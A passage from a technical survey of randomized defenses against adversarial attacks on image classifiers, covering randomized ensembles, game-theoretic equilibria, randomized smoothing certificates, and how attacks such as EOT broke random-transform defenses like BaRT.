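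Gnecco Heredia and colleagues extended this to any number of classifiers, including the infinite family that results from adding random noise to an input or to a network's weights. For each image, they take the total probability of the models that the attacker can fool separately and subtract the largest total probability that one change can fool. They call the result the matching penny gap, after a game in which one player has to guess which side of a coin the other has chosen. If the attacker can fool each of three equally likely models, and one change fools two of them, the gap is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The risk of the mixture is then exactly

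average risk of the models − average matching penny gap

The gap between the models' average risk and the mixture's risk can be as large as 1 or as small as 0. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues construct infinitely many linear classifiers around a single data point. An attacker can fool each one, but no change fools more than a negligible share of them. A mixture that draws one at random therefore has a risk of 0, while each classifier alone has a risk of 1. If the models' decision boundaries run parallel, a change that fools a stronger model also fools every weaker one. The gap is then zero, and the best single model does at least as well as any mixture.

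These formulas hold for any closed and bounded set of permitted changes, so they apply to stickers and painted patterns as well as to small pixel changes. But evaluators cannot observe q or the gap directly. To show that no single change fools both models, they would have to rule out every permitted change. In practice they run an attack, and if it misses a change that fools both, the models look more diverse than they are.

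The 2023 paper also proves a limit on how much any pool can gain. If the models are sorted from lowest risk to highest and ηₖ is the risk of the k-th model, no random choice among them can have a risk below the smallest value of ηₖ/k. Four models that each have a risk of 0.51 could in principle reach 0.51/4, or about 0.13. Dbouk and Shanbhag then trained four networks specifically to work well under random choice. On CIFAR-10, with changes capped at 8/255, these networks reached a robust accuracy of 52.1%, against 48.7% for one adversarially trained network. The gain was 3.4 points, while the limit allows more than 30, though errors on unaltered images make part of that unattainable.

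A conventional ensemble that averaged the scores of four networks reached 52.2%. Choosing one network at random did almost as well with a quarter of the computation per image. The risk of choosing at random also cannot exceed that of the worst network, a guarantee that Dbouk and Shanbhag show does not hold for averaged scores.

### Equilibria when both sides randomize

Pinot and colleagues left open whether the game has a stable outcome when both players can randomize. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) answered this question with a theorem and a small example in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*.

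In the example, an input is a number. Half of the inputs have the label −1 and sit at 0. The other half have the label +1 and sit at −1 or 1 with equal probability. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. One classifier answers +1 only for inputs below −½, and another only for inputs above ½. Under attack, each is always wrong. If the defender flips a coin to choose between them, the attacker can still move every +1 input to 0, where both classifiers answer −1. But the attacker can move an input that starts at 0 only left or right, and only one of the classifiers errs on each side, so the risk falls from 1 to ¾.

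If the attacker always moved these inputs to the right, the defender could switch to the classifier that is correct there and cut the risk to ½. So the attacker should flip a coin too. The result is a mixed Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

By the theorem, such equilibria exist in general, at least approximately. The loss must be bounded and satisfy a mild continuity condition, which the ordinary count of errors meets for standard neural networks if ties count as errors. The lowest risk a defender can guarantee with a published mixture then equals the highest risk an attacker can guarantee without seeing the classifier. The defender therefore loses nothing by revealing the probabilities. *MTDeep* used a related idea when its defender committed to a mixture in advance.

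The theorem guarantees only that the best mixture is at least as good as the best fixed classifier, not that it is better. The best mixture is also hard to find, because the attacker's side of the problem is usually NP-hard, meaning that no efficient exact method is known. Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four networks on CIFAR-10 and gained a little over one percentage point over adversarial training. Training took about four times as long as ordinary adversarial training with two networks and about twelve times as long with four. They kept the better of two runs for each setup and said that the amount of computation required made precise conclusions difficult.

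### When a fixed classifier does as well

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that randomness is never necessary for tasks with two classes. Any randomized classifier gives each input x some probability h(x) of the label 1. The defender can instead use a deterministic classifier that answers 1 whenever h(x) is above a fixed threshold α. For the usual randomized ensembles and noise defenses, the risk of the randomized classifier is exactly the average of the risks of these deterministic classifiers over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so at least one of them has a risk no higher than the randomized classifier's.

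Suppose that half of the images contain a truck, and that an attacker can always fool model A or model B but never both with one change. Choosing a model by coin flip gives a robust accuracy of 50%. So does a fixed rule that reports a truck if either model does. That rule is always right when there is a truck, because the attacker can hide it from only one model, and always wrong when there isn't, because one false alarm is enough. If only 20% of images contain a truck, requiring both models to agree before reporting one gives 80%, while the coin flip stays at 50%. This second rule reaches 80% despite missing every truck that an attacker disguises, because robust accuracy counts all errors equally.

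It follows that for two classes, some weighted vote with a suitable threshold is at least as robust as any randomized ensemble, and some vote over many noisy copies is at least as robust as a classifier that adds noise once. But a vote runs every model, so choosing one model from an ensemble at random may still save computation. The vote may also be more complex than any single network the defender can train, since combining the regions where two networks answer "truck" generally takes a larger network than either.

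With three or more classes, the theorem fails. Suppose three images with different labels are each 1.9 apart, and the attacker can move each by a distance of up to 1. The attacker can then turn any two of the images into the same altered image, but not all three. A fixed classifier has to give each shared altered image one label, so it can protect only one of the three originals, for a robust accuracy of 33%. A randomized classifier can choose between the two possible labels with equal probability on each shared image, which makes it right at least half of the time on each of the three originals.

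*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs several data distributions of this kind and identifies three conditions that the data must meet for randomness to help. The analysis covers distributions made up of separate points and compares the best possible fixed and randomized classifiers, not trained networks. In the triangle, randomness helps because the attacker can make images of different classes identical. If the classes are too far apart for this, a perfect fixed classifier exists in principle, and a random choice can help only because the available networks fall short of it.

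### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses chance to estimate an average. Start with an ordinary classifier f and an image x. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classify the noisy copy, and repeat this many times. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often:

g(x) = the label c with the highest P(f(x + noise) = c)

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018), Lecuyer and colleagues derived a guarantee for this kind of averaging. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect a published statistic, and they used the same reasoning to limit how much small changes to pixels can affect a model's output. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter then proved the best possible guarantee for Gaussian noise in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). For each label,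 the defender can compute a certificate, a radius around the image within which the label cannot change.

Let p₁ be the probability of the most common label and p₂ that of the runner-up. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ(1.28) ≈ 0.90, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The radius is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

It is measured in the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

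Suppose σ is 0.5 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the top label has a probability of at least 0.9, and every other label has a probability of at most 0.1. Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The radius exists because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one. If an attacker moves the image by a distance r, the top label's probability cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ). In the example, this lower bound is 75% at r = 0.3 and 50% at r = 0.64. The worst case is a classifier whose decision boundary is a flat plane at right angles to the attacker's change. Its label flips just beyond the radius, so nobody can prove a larger radius from the probabilities alone.

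An attacker who averages gradients over the noise, as in EOT, cannot break the certificate, because it already covers the worst possible change within its radius. The radius would hold even if the defender published f, σ and the exact probabilities for every image.

The same calculation applies to a defense that adds noise once and returns a single answer, but the guarantee is weaker. With the numbers above, an attacker who changes the image by 0.3 can make this defense wrong up to 25% of the time, even though the majority label stays the same.

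### Why the number of samples limits the radius

Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it from n noisy copies. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, explains that the formula therefore uses a lower confidence bound for p₁ and an upper one for p₂. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.87, and the radius falls from 0.64 to about 0.56.

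Even if all n copies agree, p₁ could be slightly below 1. If its true value were 0.9931, the chance that 1,000 copies would all agree is 0.9931¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.1%, so 1,000 copies cannot establish a higher value with 99.9% confidence. In general the bound is 0.001 raised to the power 1/n. This limits the radius however robust the classifier is:

| Copies, all with the same label | Lower bound for p₁ | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
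|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Each tenfold increase in computation adds less to the radius than the one before. Hardware that runs 2,000 passes a second would need 50 seconds to certify one image with 100,000 copies. The confidence level applies to each image separately, so up to about ten certificates in 10,000 could be wrong.

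Raising σ increases the radius in proportion, but it also obscures more of the image. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) notes from earlier work that smoothing can hurt some classes more than others, because it shrinks the regions where the classifier gives certain labels. If f gives a label only within a band less than about 1.35σ wide, the noise pushes most copies of an image out of the band even when the image is at its center, so the label never gets a majority.

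The confidence statement assumes that the attacker did not choose the image after seeing the noise samples, so a classifier with a fixed seed differs slightly from the one the theorem describes. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) nevertheless proves that a classifier that relies on added noise can be made deterministic while keeping its performance.

### What the certificate covers

A radius of 0.64 is small. A 32 × 32 color image has 3,072 pixel values, and a change of that size spread evenly over them would move each value by 0.0115, or about 3 of 255 brightness levels. The usual test on CIFAR-10 allows 8 levels. The certificate also doesn't cover turning a single pixel from black to white, which is a change with a norm of √3, or about 1.73.

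Patches and camouflage are much further outside the certified radius. Suppose a painted pattern covers 5% of a 224 × 224 color photograph and changes the pixel values there by 0.3. This change has a norm of about 26, roughly 40 times the radius in the example. To certify a radius of 26 with 100,000 noisy copies, the defender would need noise with a standard deviation of 6.8, nearly seven times the full range from black to white. No classifier could recognize anything in such an image.

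The certificate also concerns the image the system receives, and guarantees only that the label is stable. If the system labels a camouflaged truck as a rock, the certificate may still be valid, but it then means that small further changes to the image would not change the label to "truck".

*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that Gaussian noise of equal strength on every pixel can certify robustness only within a Euclidean ball. Researchers have developed other kinds of smoothing for other kinds of change. The 2025 paper on majority votes lists versions for changes to a limited number of pixels, for rotation and translation, and for broader changes in an image's content. Each certificate covers only the kind of change it was built for, so one for rotation, for example, does not cover new paint.

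### Certified accuracies

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a radius of at least a given size. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares several methods on CIFAR-10. The radii are in the ℓ₁ norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. Turning one pixel from black to white counts as 3 in this norm.

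| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise, ordinary training (Lecuyer and colleagues' bound) | 10.6% | 10.0% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Laplace noise, training on noisy images (same bound) | 55.7% | 33.2% | 17.0% | 6.4% |
| Uniform noise, training on noisy images | 69.8% | 59.4% | 43.7% | 29.2% |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing, Laplace noise | 84.3% | 82.0% | 78.4% | 76.1% |
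| Laplace-bridged smoothing, uniform noise | 86.1% | 85.0% | 82.7% | 81.0% |

The accuracy in the first row is about what random guessing among ten classes would achieve. Adding noise to the inputs of a classifier that was not trained on noisy images ruins its accuracy, so a buyer cannot simply add smoothing to a finished system.

The new method's gain is very large, from 29.2% to 81.0% at radius 3.0, and it needs more scrutiny than the older results in the table, which rest on direct sampling. The new method avoids most of the sampling by approximating the network as linear near each image and calculating how the noise passes through it. A real network is not linear, so unless the method also bounds the approximation error, its certificates are estimates, not guarantees.

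Attacks on smoothed classifiers usually do less damage than the certificate allows. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), measured robustness exceeded certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes this to a cautious confidence bound from only 200 samples. But the attacks were built against a different model and then transferred, and a stronger attack aimed directly at the smoothed classifier might have closed some of the gap.

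## Experiments on random transformations and random activations

The theorems above assume an attacker who finds the strongest permitted attack. An experiment can use only existing attacks, so the robust accuracy it measures is at best an upper limit on the true one. Early evaluations of randomized defenses used weak attacks, and the published accuracies fell sharply when other researchers tried stronger ones.

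### Three defenses from 2018

In their 2018 study *Obfuscated Gradients*, Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted that year by the machine-learning conference ICLR. All nine claimed robustness against a white-box attacker but did not prove it. Seven of the defenses relied on gradient masking, and new attacks broke six completely and one partly. Three of the six completely broken defenses transform the input or the activations at random.

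The random resizing defense of Xie and colleagues resizes a 299×299-pixel photograph to between 299 and 330 pixels on each side and places it at a random position in a 331×331-pixel frame of zeros. It needs no retraining. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all four of their test networks had classified correctly, it lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points. The entry that placed second in the defense track of the 2017 NeurIPS contest put this random resizing and padding in front of an adversarially trained model (*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, 2018). It scored 0.924, compared with 0.773 for the adversarially trained model alone, which placed 56th of 107.

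Xie and colleagues first tested attackers who did not know about the random layers. A strong iterative attack reduced the accuracy of the undefended Inception-v3 network to 0%, but the defended network still classified 96.9% of the same images correctly. A one-step attack with changes of up to 10 brightness levels lowered the defended network's accuracy to 52.4%. Xie and colleagues explained that iterative attacks fit the exact network too closely to transfer. Another likely reason is that these attacks stop just past the decision boundary, where a slight resize can push the image back, as can the weight noise of Zhou and colleagues.

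They also tested attackers who knew about the random layers and prepared for one resizing pattern or a small fixed set of patterns. The best of these attacks reduced Inception-v3's accuracy to 32.8%. There are 12,528 possible patterns, and Xie and colleagues called an attack on all of them "computationally impossible". EOT avoids this problem by drawing a few new patterns at each step. Athalye and colleagues used it to reduce accuracy to 0% with changes of up to 0.031 per pixel value (8 of 256 brightness levels). For every image, they also got the model to output a wrong label chosen in advance. They counted an attack as successful only if the model erred on all ten runs.

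Chuan Guo and colleagues proposed five ways to process an ImageNet photograph before classification. Two of them, JPEG compression and reducing the number of brightness levels, involve no randomness. Of the other three, one crops and rescales the image, one drops random pixels and fills them in smoothly, and one, which they called quilting, rebuilds the image from small patches of unaltered photographs. The best of the five kept more than 60% accuracy under their strongest attack. Their white-box attacks failed, which they attributed to the attacker not knowing the random draws.

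Athalye and colleagues used EOT on the cropping, BPDA on the two fixed steps, and both on the remaining two, reducing accuracy to 0%. Their detailed account gives the root-mean-square change to the images as 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their summary table lists 0.005. They tested the transformations without the adversarial training that Guo and colleagues also suggested. Guo and colleagues told them that the defense might be more robust if the attacker did not know exactly how the quilting worked.

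Dhillon and colleagues proposed stochastic activation pruning, which drops neurons at random and scales up the ones it keeps to preserve accuracy, but they tested it only against attacks that take a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues took many steps and averaged ten gradients at each one. They also had to fix a numerical instability caused by dividing by numbers close to zero in the gradient computation. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at ε = 0.031.

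| Defense | Dataset and size of change | Original test | Accuracy under EOT | Attack success with one draw per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 0.031 per pixel value | 32.8% accuracy | 0% | 100% after 200 steps |
| Random input transformations | ImageNet, root-mean-square 0.05 | Over 60% accuracy | 0% | 99.0% after 1,000 steps |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, 0.031 per pixel value | One-step attack only | 0% | 100% after 500 steps |

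The last column comes from the single-draw reruns by Gao and colleagues described earlier. The attack on random resizing needed 200 gradient computations, less than 2% of the number of patterns that had made the attack look impossible. Athalye and colleagues had attributed the failure of the original attack on activation pruning to its use of a single random draw to compute the gradient, but in the rerun a single draw per step was enough when the attacker took 500 steps. EOT was therefore enough to break these three defenses, but what the original evaluations mostly lacked was more steps and, for Guo's defense, a step size 100 times smaller.

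### The Barrage of Random Transforms

Designers responded by adding more randomness. Mixup inference, for example, blends each input with other images before classifying it. Gao and colleagues recount that *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* showed that this defense and three others, whose original evaluations were weak, were ineffective. The 2020 paper also concludes that randomness rarely helps a defense unless there is a principled reason to include it.

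*Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) introduced BaRT, a defense with a pool of 25 transforms, including noise, swirls, zooms, JPEG compression and changes of color and contrast. For each image, BaRT selects up to ten transforms, gives each one random settings and applies them in random order.

NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)* explains that the team could always break each transform when it was used alone, so any protection had to come from combining them. Earlier researchers had broken combinations of up to three weak defenses, but the Barrage seemed different for two reasons. First, the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes. Ten transforms can be applied in 3.6 million orders, before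 counting their random settings, and the attack averaged over only 40 draws per step. Second, Raff and colleagues suspected that no single change to an image could survive so many different transforms.

Measurements taken during the attack seemed to support them. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (along the same line), the similarity between gradients at successive steps averaged 0.37 with one transform and 0.016 with ten, so with ten transforms PGD was moving almost at random.

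The main results were on ImageNet, where an ordinary ResNet-50 network scored 76% on unaltered images and 0% under attack. With ten random transforms, it scored 65% and 36%. The advertised 24-fold improvement comes from comparing that 36% with the 1.5% of an adversarially trained network. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong label never succeeded against ten transforms. NVIDIA also counted the attacker's computation in the defense's favor, since running all the attacks took almost a year on its DGX servers. Athalye and colleagues had already rejected this kind of argument in 2018, on the grounds that a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

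A change to the input may still work on average even if a defense has many possible sequences and successive gradients look unrelated. The number of draws an attacker needs depends on how much the gradients vary between draws, not on how many sequences are possible. Successive gradients can also look unrelated because the attacker estimated each one badly.

### Where the Barrage evaluation went wrong

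Unlike the evaluations of 2018, Raff and colleagues' evaluation included EOT and BPDA, as *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes. The problem was how they implemented BPDA. For each transform, they trained a small neural network to imitate it and used that network's gradient in place of the real one, even when the transform's exact gradient was available.

In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) found several reasons why the imitations could be poor. Each network had six small layers, so an output pixel could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, but some transforms move pixels much further. If a zoom cuts 50 pixels off the left edge and stretches the rest, the leftmost pixel of the result comes from 50 places to the right, which the network cannot reproduce. The team had also trained the networks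 on untransformed images, but during an attack they received images that other transforms had already altered. Since the attack passes the gradient back through up to ten transforms in a row, one bad imitation can spoil the whole gradient estimate.

They rebuilt the Barrage, because its creators helped with details but could not release the code or the trained model. They tested it on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes, with changes of up to 16/255 and 40 steps of PGD with EOT:

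| How the attacker computes gradients | Accuracy, nearly full Barrage (26 transforms) | Accuracy, differentiable transforms only (21) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Trained imitations for most transforms | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Treat every transform as if it did nothing | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradients wherever they exist | 25.2% | 26.1% |

The imitations did worse than simply treating the derivative of every transform as 1. Attacks with exact gradients left about a quarter of the images correctly classified. These are not the original models, and Imagenette is easier than ImageNet, so the table does not give a corrected value for the published 36%. But it shows that the method behind that figure can miss a large share of the attacks that work.

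Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best defense of this kind they could. They assembled 33 transforms, replaced those without a gradient with smooth versions, and tuned how often and how strongly to apply each one with an automatic search. Exact gradients were no longer enough to break this defense. Standard EOT left 70.8% of the Imagenette images correctly classified, compared with 89.0% without an attack. AutoAttack's randomized mode left 88.6%, so an evaluator who relied on it would have concluded that the defense was almost perfect.

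A stronger attack reduced the accuracy to 6.3%. It made three changes to standard EOT:

- It averages the model's raw scores over the random draws and only then computes the loss, which is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the right class.
- On the backward pass, it gives more weight to the gradients that go through the network's shortcut connections. These tend to agree better across different random draws.
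- It uses momentum, so each step also follows the direction of the previous steps. The attack combines several momentum terms with different rates of decay.

All three changes matter. Momentum alone lowered the accuracy to 23%, and the other two alone lowered it to 51%. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the gains to lower variance, since the gradients of the most effective versions varied least from draw to draw. The new attack still needed more than 1,000 steps before the accuracy began to level off.

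Gao's reruns showed that ordinary PGD could break defenses with little randomness, but even standard EOT was far too weak against a well-tuned mixture of transforms, and its weak results could be mistaken for robustness. Researchers took three years to show this for the Barrage. A few months later, *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) still called the Barrage one of the few defenses that had held up against tailored attacks, and used the original version with its non-differentiable transforms. In Sitawarin's table, accuracy was about the same with and without those transforms, so there is little reason to think they add much.

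### Why training for the transforms removes the protection

Random transforms also damage ordinary images, so designers usually retrain the model on transformed images until its accuracy recovers. Gao and colleagues argued that this retraining removes most of the protection.

Suppose that F is the model without its defense and t is a random transform. After perfect retraining, the model gives the same answer whether or not the image has gone through the transform:

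F(t(x)) = F(x), for every t and every x

A model F is invariant to a random transform t if F(t(x)) = F(x) for every image x and every draw of t. This includes any altered image x + δ, so F(t(x + δ)) = F(x + δ). Any change that fools the undefended model therefore also fools the defended one, and the attacker can ignore the transform. If the model is not invariant, the transform can disrupt the attack, but it also causes errors on unaltered images.

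Gao and colleagues analyzed an example in which the input is a single number. Inputs of class +1 and class −1 are normally distributed with means 1 and −1, both with variance 1, and the classifier answers according to the sign of the input. The defense adds a random number with mean 1 to each input, which shifts inputs to the right by 1 on average and makes them noisier. The designer can then retrain the classifier, moving its decision boundary from 0 to 1, and take a majority vote over many draws to make its answers more stable.

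The table shows the results when the added number has variance 1 and the attacker can move any input by up to 0.5. The last column is robustness, which Gao and colleagues measure as the share of originally correct answers that remain correct under attack.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
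| Random shift | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Random shift, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The survival rate rises when the designer adds the random shift, falls with retraining, and returns to where it started with the vote. At this attack size, the defense never raises robust accuracy. It makes the survival rate look better mainly because it misclassifies many of the vulnerable inputs before any attack. If the attacker can move inputs by 1.5, however, the random shift raises robust accuracy from 31% to 39%, because an unpredictable answer is then better than a reliably wrong one.

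Gao and colleagues proved that in this setting robustness strictly decreases as invariance increases, then looked for the same pattern in a ResNet-34 on Imagenette, with adversarial changes of up to 8/255 and a majority vote over 500 predictions. They defended the network with up to six Barrage transforms, because training for all 25 took too much computation. Fine-tuning on transformed images brought accuracy on unaltered images back above 90%, but the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. The pattern was less sharp with Gaussian noise. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3 or more, targeted attacks, which aim for a specific wrong label, almost never succeeded before fine-tuning but succeeded far more often afterward.

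By Gao's argument, a transform that barely lowers accuracy is unlikely to protect much, and this applies to random resizing. Xie and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by at most 2.7 points without any retraining, which they presented as an advantage. The small loss means that the networks were already nearly invariant to resizing, probably because they were trained on ordinary photographs of objects at many sizes.

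The argument has a gap, because the proof covers only one-dimensional data and retraining on transformed images teaches a network to be invariant only on images like those. In principle, a network could tolerate the transforms on ordinary images and still react unpredictably to them on adversarially altered ones. Gao and colleagues name this as one direction for future defenses. In their experiments with the Barrage, though, fine-tuning on ordinary images alone made the defense nearly useless. Their criticism does not apply to the certificates of randomized smoothing, which guarantee only that the average answer is stable.

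### Whether a larger transform space can help

More randomness makes attacks harder. Gao and colleagues tested two levels of Gaussian noise on ImageNet. At a standard deviation of 0.25, PGD without averaging did well if it ran for more steps. At 0.5, averaging began to help. With 1,000 gradient computations per image, PGD produced the attacker's chosen label 40.3% of the time when it took 100 steps and averaged ten draws at each step, and 34.8% of the time when it took 1,000 steps with one draw each. Both rates are well below the near-certain success of attacks on low-randomness defenses.

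Some of this difficulty only increases the computation an evaluation needs. *Stochastic Security* observed in 2020 that evaluations typically averaged over 10 to 30 draws, and argued that attackers must use enough draws to approximate the defense's true average. For a defense with a larger transform space, 30 may be too few. The 2025 tests of DRIFT, described earlier, stopped at 20 draws while robust accuracy at 8/255 was still falling, so they don't show where it would have settled.

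Sitawarin and colleagues give the most useful evidence on how much accuracy is lost to randomness, because they compare their tuned defense with fixed networks. The attack sizes were 16/255 on Imagenette and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the accuracy without an attack and then under attack.

| Model | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defense | 95.4% / 0% | 95.1% / 0% |
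| Tuned random transforms | 89.0% / 6.3% | 81.1% / 29.9% |
| Tuned random transforms with adversarial training | 88.8% / 8.7% | 80.7% / 41.3% |
| Fixed network with adversarial training | 78.3% / 37.1% | 81.9% / 45.3% |
| Fixed network with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 87.4% / 33.2% | 81.3% / 46.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the random transforms kept accuracy at 29.9% under a strong attack but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 14 points. An adversarially trained network without randomness lost about as much accuracy on unaltered images and reached 45.3% under attack. On Imagenette, the transforms lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 6 points and gave almost no protection. A network trained with TRADES, without randomness, lost less than 2 points more and still classified a third of the images correctly under attack. These results are a strong reason to reject random transforms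 as an alternative to adversarial training.

Combining random transforms with adversarial training is more promising in principle, but it did not beat adversarial training alone on either dataset. Adversarial training depends on the strength of the attack that produces its examples. Sitawarin and colleagues could run only 50 attack steps per training example, already five times the usual number, but their attack needs more than 1,000 to reach full strength against random transforms. The randomness therefore makes the defense hard to train as well as hard to attack. They recommend that future defenses use only differentiable transforms, so that both evaluators and designers can compute exact gradients.

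Gao and colleagues suggest that a defense could split the task into independent parts, such as different sensors or frequency bands of a sound, and choose among them at random instead of disturbing the whole image. The model would have to perform well on each part alone, and an attack on one part would have to fail on the others. An attacker would then need to defeat every part within the same limit on the total change. This is at least plausible for a vehicle with both a thermal and a visible-light camera, but it depends on attacks not carrying over from one part to another.

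Other designers have tried to keep the transformation secret. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that there are few common preprocessing steps, so attackers can approximate the ones a system uses and build examples that transfer to it. It proposes encrypting a file's bytes, in blocks of 16, under a secret key before the detector processes them. This makes the preprocessing hard to guess, but the same file and key always produce the same input, so the defense is not random at inference. It targets attackers who use a substitute model and lack the key. As with MoNet's pixel key, an enemy could extract the key from a captured system.

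## Experiments on ensembles and switching among models

A defense that uses several networks needs them to fail in different ways, whether the networks vote on each image or the system picks one at random. Most experiments on ensembles test for this, directly or indirectly.

### Joining weak defenses together

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether combining several weak defenses produces a strong one. The defenses they studied are not randomized, but most ensemble defenses are also built in the hope that it does.

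Their main case was feature squeezing, which detects attacks by classifying an image three times: unaltered, with fewer brightness levels, and after a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood. If the three sets of class probabilities differ too much, the system flags the image. The two kinds of squeezing look complementary, because reducing the levels removes small changes to many pixels and the filter removes large changes to a few. The system's designers reported that it was right on 99.74% of a test set of handwritten digits, half of them altered by attackers who did not account for the defense.

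He and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew everything about the defense. They attacked the reduction in brightness levels by running an optimization attack from several random starting points. After each step they checked whether the image still fooled the network once its brightness levels were reduced, and they kept the smallest change that worked. They attacked the filter by treating it as part of the network. They used about 100 images each from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. With the designers' recommended settings, the attack succeeded on every image. The table gives the average Euclidean norm of the change it needed.

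| Defense | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer brightness levels (2 on MNIST, 8 on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median filter (3×3 on MNIST, 2×2 on CIFAR-10) | 1.29 | 0.205 |

The filter gave no protection, and a larger 5×5 filter on MNIST cut the change an attacker needed to make to 0.61. Reducing the number of brightness levels made the attacker change CIFAR-10 images 4.4 times as much, but that change is still only about 4 of 255 brightness levels per pixel value when spread evenly over the image.

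To evade the full detector, the attacker looks for an image that gets the same wrong label with and without squeezing, so that the three outputs agree. He and colleagues found the full detector not much stronger than reducing brightness levels alone. They also combined three detectors that others had designed separately. Evading all three required hardly more change to the image than evading the strongest one. They suggest that combining defenses adds so little because adaptive adversarial examples transfer between them.

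*ATHENA* (2020) argues for combining many weak defenses. It trains one network for each of many image transformations, passes every input through all of them, and combines the answers, for example by majority vote. The paper accepts that two or three transformations rarely hold up against every kind of attack, but argues that weak defenses complement each other as their number and variety grow. Different transformations do stop different attacks, but an attacker can optimize against the whole vote. When Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi tested such an attacker, the accuracy of their ensemble fell to roughly zero.

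Other designers changed the training so that the networks would differ more. ADP trains the networks to disagree about which wrong labels are most likely, and EMPIR relies on networks with very low numerical precision. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* notes that the 2020 paper *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* broke both. The 2020 paper broke thirteen defenses in all, using attacks customized for each one, although most of the defenses' designers had already run adaptive attacks.

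### Setting the odds with a game

The ensembles above use all their networks on every image. *MTDeep* draws one network per image, with probabilities that come from its game between defender and attacker. The attacker has one attack for each network and picks the one that works best against the defender's mixture. The table shows the accuracy of three MNIST networks under each attack, which takes a single gradient step and changes each pixel by up to 0.3.

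| Network drawn | Attack made for the convolutional network | Attack made for the multilayer perceptron | Attack made for the recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 11.6% | 47.5% | 74.7% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 36.4% | 2.0% | 38.1% |
| Recurrent network | 35.7% | 24.1% | 9.7% |

A defender who always uses the convolutional network gets 11.6% accuracy, because the attacker chooses the attack made for that network. Drawing the three networks with equal probability gives 24.5%, since the attacker then does best with the attack made for the perceptron, the weakest of the three. The optimal probabilities are 27.4% for the convolutional network, 6.1% for the perceptron and 66.5% for the recurrent network. With these probabilities, accuracy is about 29% under each attack, so the attacker gains nothing by switching attacks.

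MTDeep also tested six well-known ImageNet networks against universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a given network on most images. The optimal mixture, which never used two of the six networks, was 42% accurate under attack, while most of the networks alone were about 20% accurate. The mixture also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs, from 95.5% for the best single network to about 92%, according to the paper's figures.

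The team measured how much the networks differ with a score called differential immunity. For each attack, they computed (highest − lowest + 1) / (highest + 1) from the highest and lowest rates at which it fools the networks, and the score is the smallest of these values. It is 1 if every attack always fools one network and never fools some other. The MNIST networks scored 0.29 and the ImageNet networks 0.34, even though the MNIST set combined three quite different kinds of network. The team concluded that this similarity limited the benefit of switching.

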